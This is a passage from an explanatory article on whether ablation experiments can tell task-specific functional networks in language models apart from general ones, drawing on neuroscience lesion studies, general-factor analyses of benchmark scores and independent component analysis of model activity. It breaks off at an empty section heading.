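# Task-Specific and General Functional Networks in Language Models: Can Experiments Tell Them Apart?

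## What it means for a network to serve one task or all of them

A functional network in a language model is a set of units that researchers group together because the units are active at the same time or matter for the same task. The idea comes from neuroscience, which sorts brain regions into networks for functions such as language, problem solving and understanding other people. To test a network in a language model, researchers disable it and measure what the model can no longer do. If a model fails at arithmetic once a few thousand of its units are disabled, those units may form a network for arithmetic. But disabling them may also have made the model worse at everything, which a test of arithmetic alone would not reveal.

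### Units and networks

Language models predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Nearly all of them are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two kinds of working parts. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and feed-forward blocks then process each position on its own. Every head and block reads from a shared running vector, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. A unit is a single number that the model computes, either the activity of one neuron in a feed-forward block or one coordinate of a layer's output. An attention head is larger than a unit because it outputs a whole vector, but researchers disable heads in much the same way as units. The number of parts in a model depends heavily on which kind is counted. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five small models that each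 have between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 feed-forward neurons.

A brain region is one continuous patch of tissue, and a network can consist of several separate regions that take part in the same kind of task. Neuroscientists find networks mostly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Srikant, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) explain in *Program Comprehension Does Not Primarily Rely On the Language Centers* that the scanner detects blood flowing into active regions, in about a million small cubes of tissue. A measurement means little by itself, so experimenters compare two conditions, such as reading code and reading plain English.

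Three of these networks matter for the work on language models:

- The language network lies in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, review the evidence that it responds to sentences, whether heard, read or produced, and stays quiet during arithmetic, logic, music and reasoning about other people's minds. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost almost all language, can still play chess and do sums.
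- The multiple demand network lies in the prefrontal and parietal areas and becomes more active in demanding tasks of many kinds. When Srikant and colleagues scanned 24 people reading Python and 19 reading a visual programming language, code engaged this network in both groups. It did not consistently engage the language network.
- The theory of mind network supports social reasoning, the work of figuring out what others believe, want or feel. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, take it, together with the other two and a network for physical reasoning, as a template for what to look for in language models.

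The brain has networks of both kinds. The language network is tied to one sort of material, while the multiple demand network helps with maths, logic, code and working memory. A network that many tasks need is therefore a good finding, as long as researchers don't describe it as specific to one task, such as maths.

Knowing which parts belong to a network also doesn't establish what they do, because two tasks can use the same parts for different computations. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models the same facts about which arrows connect three points and changed only whether the question was about a path from A to C through B or a direct arrow from A to C. In one model, switching from the path question to the arrow question more than doubled an early attention head's influence on a later one, from 0.0107 to 0.0238 on their scale,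 and weakened the early head's influence elsewhere.

### Active, needed, sufficient

The weakest link between a network and a task is that the network is active while the model does the task. *SelectInfer* (2026), a method for running models on small devices by loading only some of their neurons, relies on this link. It compared the 40% most active neurons across batches of ten prompts. These sets overlapped by 59% to 70% for batches from the same dataset, but by only 24% to 26% for different tasks. This suggests that each task has its own pattern of activity. Two random picks of 40% would share about a quarter of their combined members, so if *SelectInfer* counts overlap that way, the cross-task figure is roughly chance. The overlap figures do not show that the model needs the active neurons. Brain scans have the same weakness. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit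 mapping of fluid intelligence*, point out that scans often show language activity in both hemispheres, although the effects of brain damage indicate that language depends mainly on the left.

A stronger link between a network and a task is necessity, which means that the model fails at the task without the network. Removing any large part of a model can hurt performance, so Li and Subramani also run a control ablation, in which they disable a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and blocks. They measure necessity as the accuracy after the control ablation minus the accuracy after disabling the real network, divided by the accuracy of the intact model. A positive value means that the network matters more for the task than a random set of the same size. The network could be equally necessary for other tasks, so Li and Subramani test separately for specificity, which is whether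 it matters for this task in particular.

The third link is sufficiency, meaning that the network can do the task with the rest of the model disabled. A network can be necessary for a task without being sufficient for it. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found sets of five attention heads whose removal lowered models' scores on a maths test by up to 60 percentage points. But when they kept the important heads and disabled most of the others, the models performed poorly. A network can also be sufficient without being necessary, since the model may have another way to reach the same answer.

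### Three ways to disable a unit

Ablation means overwriting chosen units while the model runs. The weights stay as they were, so the experimenter can undo the damage and try again elsewhere. The open choice is what to write in. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define several options, which come down to three:

- Zero ablation sets the unit to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs.
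- Altered-input ablation sets it to the value it takes on a different input. This input may be a random one, or it may be the other half of a minimal pair: two inputs that differ in one detail which changes the correct answer, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16".

Suppose an invented neuron averages 3.0 across all text, reaching 5.0 on "86 + 15" and 4.6 on "86 + 16". During the first sum, zero ablation sets it to 0, mean ablation to 3.0, and altered-input ablation to 4.6, its value on the second sum. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains that zero ablation removes both the average and the variation around it, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, add that zero is an arbitrary value that can push the model far outside its normal range of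 activity. Mean and altered-input ablation keep the model closer to normal and preserve whatever stays constant across the inputs, such as routine grammar processing.

The choice of ablation method can affect whether a neuron looks specific or general. If the constant part of a neuron's output supports all text processing, zero ablation will damage every task, and the neuron will look general. Altered-input ablation keeps that constant part, so the same neuron may look specific. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar effect for circuits, the parts of a model that causal tests tie to a task. When the replacement values came from other inputs, circuits had a small advantage on the band of inputs they came from, and it was statistically significant in every model. With mean ablation the advantage was not significant in any model, and with zero ablation it disappeared, reversing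 in two models. Some of this difference may be a floor effect, because the harsher ablations drove accuracy in the larger models close to zero, leaving little room for an advantage to appear. Li and Subramani, however, reached the same conclusions when they repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. Researchers can only tell whether the method matters in a given experiment by trying more than one.

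### Four results, and what each leaves open

Suppose researchers disable a network and then run a task-specific benchmark, meant to measure one ability, and a general benchmark, meant to measure ability across many subjects. The two results can combine in four ways.

| Task-specific benchmark | General benchmark | Readings that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Holds | The network serves the task, or the task is easier to disrupt |
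| Falls | Falls about as much | The network serves everything, or the ablation was crude |
| Falls most | Falls | The network serves the task and others too, or general damage hit a fragile task hardest |
| Holds | Holds | The model does not need these units, or other units took over |

Bair and colleagues report a clear case in which disabling a few attention heads harms one task and leaves general performance almost unchanged. They switched off random batches of heads, recorded the score each time, and fitted a regression that assigns an effect to only a few heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the top five heads for GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6 points and the average of four general benchmarks by 1.0 point. Disabling the same heads lowered the score on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points, so they are not tied to the wording of one dataset.

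When Li and Subramani disabled circuits made of whole heads and blocks, performance fell across tasks. Disabling a task's own circuit hurt the task hardly more than disabling the circuits of five other tasks did. The difference was 0.7 points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. When the circuits were made of single neurons, the difference rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points. The same models on the same six tasks therefore look general when whole heads and blocks are disabled and task-specific when single neurons are. In one case, disabling the neurons selected for a task left accuracy on it unchanged; the task was to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

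The third row of the table is the easiest to misread. Bair and colleagues found heads they call universal, and disabling just one of these in Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores by 81.3 points on maths, 63.4 on code and 37.9 on the general benchmarks. The damaged model repeated one sentence of its reasoning over and over, or returned the same program whatever the question was. Disabling the five real maths heads together lowered the maths score by about 50 points, so if someone had run only the maths tests, this one head would have looked like a far better maths head than all five. A drop on the target task therefore can't show whether a head is specific to that task unless other tasks are tested too.

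Adding one general benchmark may not be enough either. In two smaller Llama models, Bair and colleagues found heads whose removal lowered scores to chance on both a test of hazardous knowledge and MMLU, a widely used exam in many subjects. The average score on three other general benchmarks hardly changed. An experimenter who used only MMLU as a general benchmark would have concluded that removing the heads harmed performance on all tasks, while one who used only the other three would have concluded that it harmed only the hazardous-knowledge task. Bair and colleagues suspect that these heads handle multiple-choice questions about knowledge in any subject.

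### How much of the ability is gone

Percentage points are a poor currency for comparing two benchmarks, because a model that guesses still gets some answers right. A fairer measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that the ablation removes:

(before − after) / (before − chance)

As an invented example, suppose both tests have four answer options, so chance is 25%. If the maths score falls from 80% to 50%, the model has lost 30 of its 55 points above chance, or 55%. If the general score falls from 70% to 68%, it has lost 2 of 45, or 4%. That large gap supports the view that the network is specific to maths. If the general score had instead fallen to 46%, maths would still seem to have suffered more, with a raw fall of 30 points against 24, but the shares lost would be nearly equal, at 55% and 53%.

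Three of the four general benchmarks in that study offer four options and one asks for yes or no, so guessing yields about 31% on average. If the intact model scored around 70% (an assumed figure), the universal head's fall of 37.9 points would remove almost all of the model's above-chance performance. The result would then show that performance falls on every task, but no longer that it falls most on maths.

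The formula becomes unstable when the model starts near chance. If accuracy is 30% before the damage and guessing gives 25%, a single percentage point is a fifth of the model's ability. The formula also can't correct for some tasks breaking more easily than others. For example, a word problem might have eight steps that must all succeed, while a general question has only one. If general damage lowers the success rate of every step from 99% to 93%, accuracy on the general question falls by 6%, while accuracy on the word problem falls by 39%, from 92% to 56%. Damage that affects every step equally can therefore look specific to word problems.

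### Double dissociation

To control for fragile tasks, researchers can disable a second network and test a second task. The result is a double dissociation if disabling network A hurts task 1 more than disabling network B does, while disabling B hurts task 2 more than disabling A does. For example, disabling A might lower performance by 40% on maths and 5% on grammar, while disabling B lowers it by 8% on maths and 30% on grammar.

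Each comparison is within one task, so it doesn't matter that one task is more fragile than the other. Suppose networks differed only in how much general damage losing them causes, and more damage never improved performance on any task. Then losing the more damaging network would hurt both maths and grammar at least as much as losing the other. The crossed pattern contradicts that, so there must be at least two kinds of damage, but the pattern establishes nothing more. A might serve maths and twenty other tasks, and A and B might both contribute to something nobody tested.

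Neuroscientists have long used this logic on patients. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, applied it to 80 people with lasting, localized brain damage. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on knowledge, declines after damage to the frontal lobes. Parts of the multiple demand network and the language network lie side by side there, with borders that vary from person to person, so the decline could come from damage to either network.

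Woolgar and colleagues therefore built two probability maps from scans of healthy people. For the multiple demand network, 63 people remembered the positions of four or eight squares in a grid, and the map recorded where the harder version raised activity. For the language network, 220 people read sentences and lists of made-up words. A pair of stimulus sets like this, where one requires the ability and the other doesn't, is called a localizer. Each map shows the proportion of people who had the effect at each point in the brain. The researchers laid every patient's lesion over both maps and added up the values inside it to estimate how much of the damage fell in each network.

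They then estimated how much fluid intelligence each patient had lost. They measured the current level with two puzzle tests and predicted the level before the injury from age and a reading test that reflects earlier IQ, using an equation fitted to 33 healthy people. Patients with more damage to the multiple demand network tended to have lost more (r = −0.30, p = 0.003), while damage to the language network showed no significant correlation with the loss (r = 0.04, p = 0.35). Holding damage to the other network constant barely changed these results. The pattern also held in separate analyses of the 44 patients with frontal damage and the 46 with damage on the left.

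That is half of a double dissociation. For the other half, 79 of the patients had one minute per letter to name as many words as they could beginning with F, A and S. Damage to the language network predicted worse scores (r = −0.28, p = 0.007), but damage to the multiple demand network did not (r = 0.17, p = 0.07).

Woolgar and colleagues got this second result only after correcting for fluid intelligence. Raw word-naming scores rose with fluid intelligence (r = 0.41), so they subtracted the part that intelligence predicted and correlated the damage with the remainder. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and language models' benchmark scores likewise share a general factor, a single statistical dimension behind most of their correlation. A score meant to measure one ability will therefore partly reflect this general factor. The correlations with damage are also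 modest. One of −0.30 accounts for about 9% of the variation between patients. Some of the noise arises because researchers have to estimate each patient's pre-injury abilities and because lesions don't follow the borders of networks. Experimenters avoid both problems with a language model because they can test the intact model and ablate exactly the units they choose.

The finding about fluid intelligence is disputed. Cipolotti and colleagues tested 227 patients and 165 healthy people on a different puzzle test, Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. Patients with damage to the right frontal lobe did worst, with 6.5 of 12 items correct against 8.7 for healthy people. Among the 176 patients with usable scans, those with damage in the multiple demand network did not differ significantly from those without (p = 0.17), and the extent of that damage did not significantly predict their scores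 (p = 0.41). But the first comparison is weak because only 23 of the 176 had no damage there. Cipolotti and colleagues also measured extent as the share of the lesion that lies inside the network, whereas Woolgar and colleagues added up the amount of damage to the network. On the first measure, a tiny lesion wholly inside the network scores higher than a huge one that destroys far more of the network but extends beyond it. When Cipolotti and colleagues analysed the network's parts separately, damage to one part, on the right side, did predict poorer performance.

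## What "overall performance" measures

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73 overall and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as maths and coding. Researchers can speak of a model's overall performance because of this pattern. But the pattern has several possible causes, and only some involve a network that serves every task.

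### From correlations to a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single hidden variable, *g*, accounts for the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests. Factor analysis, which grew out of this idea, is a way to search for a small number of hidden variables that could have produced a table of correlations.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, correlated the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The tests include HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene; GSM8K, a set of maths word problems; and a high-school exam in European history.

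| | HellaSwag | GSM8K | European history |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 1 | 0.68 |
| European history | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1 |

Each test has a loading, which is its own correlation with the hidden factor. If one factor produces all the correlations, then the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. That gives three equations with three unknowns, and the first solution is:

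HellaSwag loading = √(0.58 × 0.79 / 0.68) = 0.82

The same step gives 0.71 for GSM8K and 0.96 for history. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, so the shares are 67%, 50% and 93%, an average of 70%.

Machine learning researchers more often use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across models. For this table the first component accounts for 79% of the variance. The figure is higher because, as Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains, principal components leave no room for errors peculiar to one test and treat all variance as shared. The number of tests matters too. If *k* tests all correlate at *r*, the first component accounts for this share:

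(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

If ten tests correlate with each other at only 0.5, the first component still explains 55% of the variance. Such percentages are only loosely comparable between studies that use different methods and numbers of tests.

One factor can reproduce most tables of three positive correlations, so the exact fit above is no evidence for a single factor. A single-factor model can fail with twelve tests, and Ilić and Gignac's did. They got an acceptable fit only after adding a smaller factor for knowledge and reading and allowing a few pairs of similar tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. The general factor still accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

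### One factor or several

The early studies disagreed about how many factors there are. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed models of the GPT-3 generation and found three correlated factors, which it interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. It used about as many tasks as models and reported a poor fit. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found one dominant component in models trained only to predict text, before any training to follow instructions.

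Newer work mostly finds one large factor too. Kearns used 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that early language models did badly on. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used ten current benchmarks, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used five well-known ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a larger and harder set of benchmarks.

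| Study | Models | Tests | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, 65.6% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | First component, nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 on | First component, about half |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Largest factor, 72% of the shared variance |
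| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90% |

The factor may be getting weaker. When Krakauer split his models by period and used four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance in models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% in models from September 2024 on. He suggests that models specialized for reasoning caused the drop, but grants that the later group, with only four models, is too small to confirm a second factor. The drop could also be a ceiling effect, because once all the leading models score above 90% on a test, their scores differ too little to correlate strongly with scores on other tests.

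Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index on the dominant dimension. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, rising as the model's capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. The scale's units are partly a matter of choice. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a step from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in ability as a step from 115 to 130.

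Epoch AI found a second component in the variation that the single dimension leaves unexplained, though it barely stood out from noise. Models at one end were good at operating a computer and carrying out long tasks, but weaker at video and the hardest maths. The five models highest on this component were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest came from OpenAI. The component may therefore reflect what each company chose to train for rather than how abilities are organised inside a model.

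### Why the scores correlate

Spearman's own explanation was a single mechanism that every test draws on. In language models, this would be some shared machinery, perhaps a general multiple demand network, that works better in some models than in others.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, answered that Spearman's data were consistent with a general ability but did not require one. He simulated test scores with dice and got the same pattern of correlations without any element common to all the scores. In the later form of his theory, the mind has many small processes and each test draws on a sample of them. As *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains, any two tests then share some processes, and this overlap alone makes their scores correlate. *Measuring mental capacity* compares the two theories and concludes that they are statistically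 indistinguishable, although they differ radically on how the brain works.

Van der Maas and colleagues added a third explanation in 2006, and *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) discusses it alongside the other two. They proposed that abilities start out separate and help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more from a maths book, and something similar could happen while a language model trains on text. The two abilities would end up correlated even if they relied on separate mechanisms.

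For language models, a fourth explanation is that some are much larger than others and have trained on more and better data, which improves every ability at once. Ruan and colleagues found that within each model family, the first component rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the computation used in training. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor. Kearns tested how much of the correlation between subtasks is explained by size, by subtracting from each score what the model's size predicted. The average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. But parameter count is a rough measure of what makes one model better than another. Two models of equal size may be years apart in data and training methods, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of model release dates correlate more strongly for that reason.

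Kearns goes further and calls the dominant factor a proxy for size, but his results don't quite support that. In his preferred analysis, which includes model size and corrects the scores for guessing and for the S-shaped curve, two factors of 41% and 36% replace the dominant one. The correction alone gives almost the same split, at 41% and 37%. The single dominant factor therefore seems to have depended more on treating scores as straight lines than on leaving out size.

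Epoch AI describes another possibility, in which the abilities are unrelated but developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would then look roughly the same as if one deep ability governed everything.

### A general factor with no general network

Thomson's argument is easy to check for functional networks. Suppose a family of invented models has six networks, and each network serves exactly two of four tasks:

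| Network | Maths | Code | History | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | | |
| B | yes | | yes | |
| C | yes | | | yes |
| D | | yes | yes | |
| E | | yes | | yes |
| F | | | yes | yes |

The six networks vary in strength from model to model, independently and with equal variance. A model's score on a task is the sum of the strengths of the three networks that serve it. Any two tasks share one of their three networks, so their scores correlate at 1/3. By the formula above, the first component accounts for (1 + 3 × 1/3) / 4, or 50% of the variance, and all four tasks load on it equally. A researcher who saw only the scores would report a general factor, even though no network serves more than two tasks.

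More overlap makes the factor look stronger. If there are four networks and each serves three of the four tasks, then each task uses three networks and shares two of them with any other task. The correlations between tasks rise to 2/3, and the first component explains 75% of the variance, the same share that Haznitrama and colleagues found in 156 real models.

Disabling the networks would give different results. If all six are equally strong in one of these models, removing network A lowers the model's maths and code scores by a third and leaves its history and grammar scores unchanged. An experimenter who tested only maths and history would call A a maths network, and one who tested only maths and code might call it general.

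Conversely, a part that every task needs adds nothing to the general factor if it works equally well in every model, because the factor reflects only differences between models. For example, if every model had an equally good version of the universal attention head that Bair and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, no analysis of benchmark scores could detect it.

A correlation across models is therefore weak evidence about what happens inside any one of them. For example, theory of mind scores correlate with scores for understanding implied meaning across 48 models, but a model could still use separate units for the two abilities. The same problem arises in psychology. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* reports on 101 young adults who did nine cognitive tasks on 100 occasions over six months. The general factor was much less prominent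 in one person's daily variation than in the differences between people, and the pattern varied from person to person. This is only an analogy for language models, since daily variation is a milder change than ablation. But the study shows that inferring how one person's mind works from differences between people can fail, even where the general factor is best established.

### What a general benchmark has to contain

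To find out whether an ablation damaged one ability or all of them, experimenters need a general benchmark that would register damage to any of them. A plain average often fails to do this. The public leaderboard that Kearns took his data from reports a single score for BIG-Bench Hard, and he had to recover the 19 subtasks from the raw results. Suppose a model scores 70% on each subtask, and an ablation leaves it guessing on one that has two answer options. Its score on that subtask falls to 50%, but the average falls by only about one point. The average would fall by about the same amount if every subtask had lost one point, so experimenters can't tell from it whether the ablation destroyed one ability or slightly damaged all of them.

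Replacing the average with a general factor score doesn't help much, because the two are almost the same. Krakauer's first component gives its five benchmarks nearly equal weights, from 0.44 to 0.46. A capability index has a further problem because it describes each model by one number and assumes the usual profile of scores for that number. A model that has lost its maths ability and kept everything else has a profile that no ordinary weaker model shares, but the index would only place it somewhat lower on the scale. Reporting the share of above-chance accuracy lost in each subject avoids both problems.

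The subjects also have to differ from one another. Three of the knowledge tests that Ilić and Gignac used correlate at 0.98 or 0.99, so including all three is close to counting one test three times. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models Raven's puzzles as images, and the scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but an ablation that destroyed the ability to solve such puzzles might well leave scores on a standard battery unchanged. A good battery also needs some subjects close to the target. If the target is arithmetic, for example, ablating a network with a somewhat wider role would also lower scores on code and formal logic. The target itself should be left out of the comparison, which takes some care with MMLU because it includes several maths exams.

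The effects of answer format can be mistaken for differences in ability. On text versions of Raven's puzzles, GPT-5 scored 54.0% when it chose among eight options and 60.5% when it had to write out the answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 56.0% to 38.5%. If every general test is multiple choice and the target task isn't, damage to a model's ability to write long answers will look like damage to its ability on the target task. The general tests and the target task should therefore both include every answer format used.

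Finally, the intact model must score well above chance on every subject, and each subject needs enough questions. Kearns's smallest subtask has 146 questions, so a score of 70% on it has a margin of about 7 points either way from sampling error alone. Asking the same questions before and after the ablation narrows the margin for the difference, but a drop of two or three points in one small subject may still be noise.

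## Networks found without task labels

Researchers can learn little about a model's inner organisation from benchmark scores, so they also record the activity of its units. One approach is to run a model on many texts and group the units whose activity rises and falls together, without deciding beforehand which abilities to look for. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, did this with independent component analysis, a method that neuroscientists use to find networks in brain scans.

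### Splitting activity into networks

Liu and colleagues studied GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. They treated each coordinate of each feed-forward block's output as a unit, which gives 9,216 units in GPT-2 and 114,688 in ChatGLM3-6B. Each unit produces one value per token, much as a brain scan gives one value for each small cube of tissue.

Independent component analysis assumes that a few hidden signals lie behind all this activity, and that each unit's output is a weighted sum of them:

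X = AS

X holds the recorded outputs, S the hidden signals and A the weights. The experimenter knows only X and has to work out the other two. As an invented example, suppose that over four tokens one hidden signal takes the values 1, 0, 1, 0 and another takes the values 0, 0, 1, 1. Three units mix them like this:

| Unit | Weight on signal 1 | Weight on signal 2 | Recorded output |
|---|---|---|---|
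| a | 2 | 0 | 2, 0, 2, 0 |
| b | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.5, 0, 1.6, 0.1 |
| c | 0 | 3 | 0, 0, 3, 3 |

The analysis starts from the last column and recovers the weights in four steps:

1. Whitening subtracts each unit's average, then recombines and rescales the recordings into new signals that have equal variance and no correlation with each other.
2. Uncorrelated signals can still depend on each other in other ways, so the algorithm searches for combinations that are as independent as possible. A sum of independent signals looks more like a bell curve than the signals themselves do. The algorithm therefore adjusts its weights until each combination is as far from a bell curve as it can get, and keeps the combinations at right angles so that it never finds the same one twice.
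3. Reversing the whitening gives A, with one weight for every pair of unit and signal.
4. Thresholding discards the small weights. With a cut-off of 1, units a and b form one network and unit c forms another.

The experimenter chooses how many networks the analysis returns. Liu and colleagues chose ten, so getting ten is not evidence that a model contains ten networks. That evidence has to come from finding the same networks in other texts.

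### Networks that recur

Liu and colleagues extracted ten networks, to use as templates, from 400 texts: 100 each from datasets of news articles (AG News), encyclopedia articles (WikiText-2), maths problems (MathQA) and computer programs (CodeNet). They then analysed 100 further texts one by one and counted how many of the resulting networks matched each template. They measured the similarity of two networks by dividing the number of units in both by the number in either. They counted scores above 0.2 as matches because networks with such scores looked similar to the eye.

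That cut-off is lenient. Two networks of 30 units count as a match if they share 11, so nearly two thirds of each can differ. A 15-unit network also matches a 72-unit network that contains all of it. Still, two random sets of 30 units from GPT-2 would usually share none, so chance alone would rarely produce a match.

In Qwen, six of the ten templates recurred more than a handful of times:

| Template | News | Encyclopedia | Maths | Code |
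|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 64 | 73 | 55 | 58 |
| 10 | 64 | 70 | 55 | 2 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 59 |
| 6 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

The counts compare kinds of text rather than tasks, because Qwen was only reading these texts, not solving problems or writing programs. Template 7 looks like a general network, but it might respond to something as simple as punctuation. Template 8 looks like a network for code, but it could follow any of the features that distinguish code from prose, such as brackets, indentation and line breaks. One check would be to shuffle the lines of each program, which keeps the symbols but destroys the logic. If template 8 still appeared, it would probably be tracking how code looks. Template 10 recurs in news, encyclopedia articles and maths problems but hardly ever in code. MathQA poses its problems in ordinary English, so this template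 may separate prose from code rather than one ability from another.

The columns may also not be comparable. The description of the method suggests that all four datasets share one set of ten templates, but it could also mean that each dataset has its own set. If the sets are separate, template 8 for code and template 8 for news would be unrelated networks.

GPT-2's counts are harder to connect to abilities. Its template 6 had 87 matches in news and 107 in code, but only 4 in encyclopedia articles and 6 in maths. No obvious ability is needed for news and programs but not for the other two. Formatting could explain the pattern, because WikiText-2 and MathQA have spaces before punctuation marks, while news articles and programs generally don't. The templates aren't cleanly separate either. If each of 100 programs gave ten networks, some of those 1,000 networks must have matched more than one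 template, because the matches for code total 1,021.

The method nearly failed on ChatGLM3-6B, the largest of the three models. It produced 19 matches across all templates and datasets, compared with 648 in Qwen and 2,716 in GPT-2. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few, and that short texts don't contain enough data to extract more. That is plausible, but the counts would also be this low if ChatGLM3 had no stable networks of this kind. Testing the explanation would require a new count with longer texts and more components.

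Later work from the same group makes that second possibility less likely. To detect models copied from other models, *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) extracts 64 networks from each model and compares how their activity rises and falls when two models read the same ten texts. The best-matched pair of networks from ChatGLM3-6B and its close relative ChatGLM2-6B had a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.32 for ChatGLM2-6B and the unrelated LLaMA3-8B. ChatGLM3-6B therefore seems to share at least one network with its relative. But each figure is the highest of 4,096 possible pairs, and one pair of networks responding to the same feature of the text would be enough to produce it.

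### Disabling the networks

To find out whether the networks matter, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on eight datasets, giving it further training on each one, and then disabled ten networks at once. These contain under 2% of the units. As a control, they disabled 15% of the units at random. Five of the eight results are:

| Dataset | Task | Intact | Random 15% disabled | Ten networks disabled |
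|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Judge whether a film review is positive | 91.6% | 90.8% | 54.4% |
| AG News | Sort news into four subjects | 86.1% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| QNLI | Judge whether a sentence answers a question | 87.5% | 85.7% | 68.1% |
| MNLI | Judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, or neither | 68.5% | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| SQuAD | Answer questions about a passage (overlap with the right answer) | 34.0% | 31.5% | 13.4% |

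The ablation also lowered scores on the other three datasets, removing about 90% of GPT-2's above-chance accuracy on SST-2, half on AG News and a quarter on MNLI.

The other two models, which answered from prompts without fine-tuning, did far worse. Qwen scored zero on five of seven datasets, including SST-2, which has only two possible answers. A model that had lost the ability to classify film reviews but still chose one of the two answers would be right about half the time. The zero suggests that Qwen had stopped giving usable answers, and a model in that state would fail every test regardless of what the disabled units used to do.

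Liu and colleagues also disabled networks one at a time, but only in GPT-2 on AG News. Disabling network 5, which has 36 units, cut accuracy from 86.1% to 57.5%, almost as much as disabling all ten networks did. Disabling network 10, which has 72 units, lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. Networks 7 and 9 have 15 units each, but disabling one lowered accuracy by 1.3 points and disabling the other lowered it by 18.6.

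No single network has a score on two tasks, so none of the four possible ablation results can be assigned to any of them. Network 5 may help GPT-2 only with sorting news, or GPT-2 may need it for every task. The combined ablations don't settle this either, because Liu and colleagues apparently extracted new networks for each dataset. In GPT-2, ten networks contain 58 distinct units for SST-2 but 213 for QNLI. Liu and colleagues also report no separate ablation of Qwen's template 7 or template 8, which would have directly tested whether one is general and the other specific to code.

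Liu and colleagues also ran the reverse test. They kept the attention heads and the units in the networks, and disabled the rest of the feed-forward output. On AG News, GPT-2 scored 68.5% with ten networks (86 units), 84.6% with 128 networks (830 units) and 86.1%, the same as the intact model, with 512 networks (1,606 units). ChatGLM3-6B scored 90.4% with about a tenth of its units, compared with 91.3% when intact. The researchers conclude that roughly 10% of the units are enough for acceptable performance, although GPT-2 needed 17% to match its full score on AG News.

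The reverse test has no control that keeps an equal number of random units, so we can't tell how much of this success depends on which units are kept. Some of the scores are also poor measures of ability. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognize grammatical sentences, Qwen and ChatGLM3 both score exactly 69.13% whenever they keep 64 networks or more, most likely because both models call every sentence grammatical, which is correct for about 69% of them.

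### A few units that everything depends on

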